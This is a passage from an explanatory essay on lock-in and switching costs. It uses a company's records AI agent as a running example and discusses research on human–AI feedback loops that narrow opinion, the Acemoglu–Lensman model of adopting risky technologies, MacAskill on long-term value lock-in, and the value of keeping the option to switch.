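Uncertainty widens this gap for the same reason that it raises the threshold for any commitment that is hard to undo. Dixit found a significant gap even when the costs of entry and exit were small, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* reports that it tends to widen as these costs grow. This may explain why firms often stay in business for long periods while losing money, as *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) observes.

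Removing the records agent will probably cost more as staff come to depend on it. If removal costs $1 million, the company should keep the agent unless its yearly benefit falls below $50,000. If removal costs $2 million, the company gains nothing by removing the agent, even if it has become useless.

A manager who asks every year whether leaving now is worth the cost may be right to answer no each time, even as that cost keeps rising. The manager also has to ask whether it is worth acting to stop the cost from rising.

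### When nobody can do it the old way

Going back can also become much harder all at once. If five clerks know the old filing system, the first four can leave without much effect, since the fifth can still train others. When the fifth leaves, the company has to reconstruct the system from whatever the clerks wrote down. The old index also becomes less useful as the agent files more documents, because it doesn't cover them.

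Sometimes the decision depends partly on other people. Puffert describes a study by Cowan and Gunby of farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects. Chemicals that drift over from neighbouring fields often make this impossible unless the neighbours change methods too. The company would have a similar problem if its auditors came to accept only records in the agent's format.

### Learning from people who learn from the agent

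The agent may also learn from its users. When a clerk corrects a label, the agent treats the correction as independent evidence. But if the clerk learned the categories from the agent, the correction partly reflects the agent's own earlier judgement.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. A group of $N-1$ people and one AI system all try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new, noisy measurements. The system combines the people's opinions and reports the result back to them, and both sides treat what they hear as independent evidence. The system gives each person's opinion a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the system's opinion a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. The group almost certainly settles on a wrong answer if

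$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1 .$$

The left-hand side is the factor that multiplies the group's confidence each time it goes through the system and comes back. With a factor of 0.9, the group counts each measurement about ten times ($1+0.9+0.81+\dots$). People become overconfident, but old and new measurements end up with similar weight, so the errors still average out. With a factor of 1.1, an early measurement has over 100 times the weight of a new one after 50 rounds, and new evidence can no longer correct it.

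If the records agent works with 20 people and both weights are 0.2, the factor is 0.8. With weights of 0.3, it is 1.8. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be small, since "wrong" here only means not exactly right. The weights also stay fixed in the basic version, whereas real users may stop trusting a system that keeps making mistakes.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a controversial topic. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority, played by the same model, which had read all their opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of the scale. On one topic, they went from balanced to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 after 200 rounds. The simulated people were told to trust the authority and received no new facts, so this is weak evidence about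 how real people would behave.

Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in the users' messages. Over the whole period, variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three model updates they could test. In a further analysis of the most active users, updates were associated with less variety in all six versions of the test, but only two results were statistically significant. Something else may have changed at the same time as the updates, and the researchers call the evidence early-stage.

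*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises experiments in which writers got ideas from a language model. Readers rated their individual stories as more creative, but the stories were also more similar to one another.

Adapting a model to each user might help. In simulations of people who write with AI, *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that stronger personalisation preserved more variety in the long run. Qiu and colleagues are less hopeful, because personalisation could turn one shared echo chamber into many small ones. Both could be right, since a population can hold many views even if each person has stopped learning.

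### Rehearsing the way back

The company can measure its dependence on the agent by practising without it. Once a year, a department could spend a day finding and filing current records by hand. The results might look like this:

| Rehearsal | Time to find 20 records | Staff who can do it | Estimated cost of going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 hours | 6 | $40,000 |
| After 1 year | 5 hours | 4 | $70,000 |
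| After 2 years | 9 hours | 2 | $130,000 |

If the cost keeps rising by about 80% a year, it will pass $400,000 by the fourth year. A company that might gain $400,000 from a better system therefore has less than two years to act, and even less if training a clerk takes six months. It should probably respond to a fall in the number of trained staff before it responds to the cost, because the cost will jump when the last two leave.

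A rehearsal can also reveal undocumented dependencies, such as a billing program that stops when the agent's labels are missing. The company should therefore run it on a copy of the system or for a short period, to limit any disruption. A rehearsal that uses last year's files, or lets people ask the agent for hints, will make working without the agent look easier than it is.

Feedback between the agent and its users needs a separate test, because the filing may seem to be going well. In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, opinions became less varied before they settled completely, so a loss of variety can be an early warning. But it can also be a good sign, for example if clerks have stopped using three names for the same kind of invoice. To tell which it is, the company could ask clerks to label a sample of batches without seeing the agent's suggestions, then check the labels against something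 independent, such as what auditors later asked for. If clerks agree with the agent more each year but predict the auditors' requests no better, they are probably just learning the agent's habits.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

A whole economy can face the same problem. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may do serious harm, which they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, some industries using the new technology will be unable to switch back to the old one. Schools, in one of their examples, may be unable to withdraw language models even after it becomes clear that these harm learning. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but every year without one makes it less likely.

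An industry should adopt the technology when the immediate gain is greater than the expected loss from getting stuck with it. In the simplest case, this means

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)\,Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right].$$

$Q_N$ and $Q_O$ are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and $g_N$ and $g_O$ are their growth rates. $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster will ever come, and $\lambda$ is its chance of arriving in a given year if one is coming. $\eta$ is the chance that the industry then can't switch back. The harm is $\delta$ times the new technology's output, and $\rho$ is the discount rate. The brackets contain the value of everything the industry would lose from then on.

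In the worked example, $\mu$ starts at 20%, $\lambda$ is 5%, $\eta$ is 50% and $\rho$ is 4%. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%. Harm ranges from one to five times output. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ has fallen to about 8%. The most dangerous industry would gain 13% of its old output by switching at that point, but its expected loss would be 78%. After 45 years, the gain is 31% and the expected loss is 27%, so the industry should switch. Adoption across the whole economy takes about 40 years.

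If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth in the technology also means faster growth in the harm it does, and this harm is permanent if the industry can't switch back. The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate. At a discount rate of 4%, permanent harm counts seven times as much with growth of 3.8% as with growth of 2.6%. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

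In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. The economists suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record.

The case for adopting the technology slowly relies on the assumption that society learns about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use in a few industries might teach people how to use the technology safely, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They also stress that nobody knows the values of these parameters.

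### Values and institutions that last for centuries

Some writers use "lock-in" for much longer periods. *Here Are The Pathways* defines it as some feature of the world, usually a bad one, staying the same for centuries or more. A common objection is that the effects of what people do today will fade over such periods, unless humanity dies out. The philosopher William MacAskill argues against this objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

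MacAskill's summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, lists several developments that could make present choices last, including institutions enforced by advanced AI, a worldwide concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first people who never die. He isn't very confident that any of these will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to be worth trying to influence. The evidence is weaker than for keyboards or coal wagons because nothing like these developments has happened before.

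Trying to prevent this kind of lock-in could create a central power that itself becomes permanent. MacAskill worries that the cultures that survive will be the ones best at entrenching themselves, and would like institutions that keep any one of them from taking over. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* points out that this would take a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values.

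### Commitments worth making

Every large choice rules out some later options. A company that had to keep every change reversible would need to maintain all its old systems forever. A rule against large changes with unclear effects would have held back the industrial revolution, and people at the time might not have learned much by waiting.

Delay can also strengthen whatever is already in place. While the company waits for better evidence about the agent, its staff keep building spreadsheets around the old index, which makes the index harder to replace. In Britain, rules that once protected coal wagon owners from unfair treatment by the railways later helped keep obsolete wagons running for decades. A critic of lock-in should therefore compare the new arrangement with what the old one is likely to become, since the old one may get harder to leave.

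Some arrangements are valuable because they are hard to reverse. Drivers benefit from a rule about which side of the road to use only if everybody expects it to last. Puffert considers the variety of railway gauges (the distances between the rails) a much greater source of inefficiency than the standard gauge itself, which many engineers think is too narrow. Australia still has three regional standards, and Spain has put off converting its tracks because it would cost an estimated $5 billion. An early commitment to almost any common gauge would have been better than leaving the question open. If the company promises never to delete customers' files without 90 days' notice, customers can rely on the promise only if the company can't easily withdraw it.

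A commitment like this is easiest to defend when the people it binds have agreed to it and the worst outcome is bearable. Customers who dislike the company's terms can take their files elsewhere, but people born under a permanent world government could not leave it.

The company can adopt the agent fully and still pay to keep the ability to switch, which is different from refusing to choose. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it will want to switch to something worth $400,000 more. With yearly rehearsals and some training, switching would cost $100,000, for a net gain of $300,000. Without them, switching would soon cost more than $400,000, and the company would stay where it is. The ability to switch is therefore worth 10% of $300,000, or $30,000 a year. If rehearsals and training cost $10,000 a year, the company should pay for them. Running the old system alongside the agent for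 $60,000 a year because nobody wanted to decide between them would waste money.

If the chance of wanting to switch is below about 3.3% a year, even the rehearsals cost more than they are worth. The company should then let the option to switch lapse, but its managers should decide this while they can still afford to keep it.
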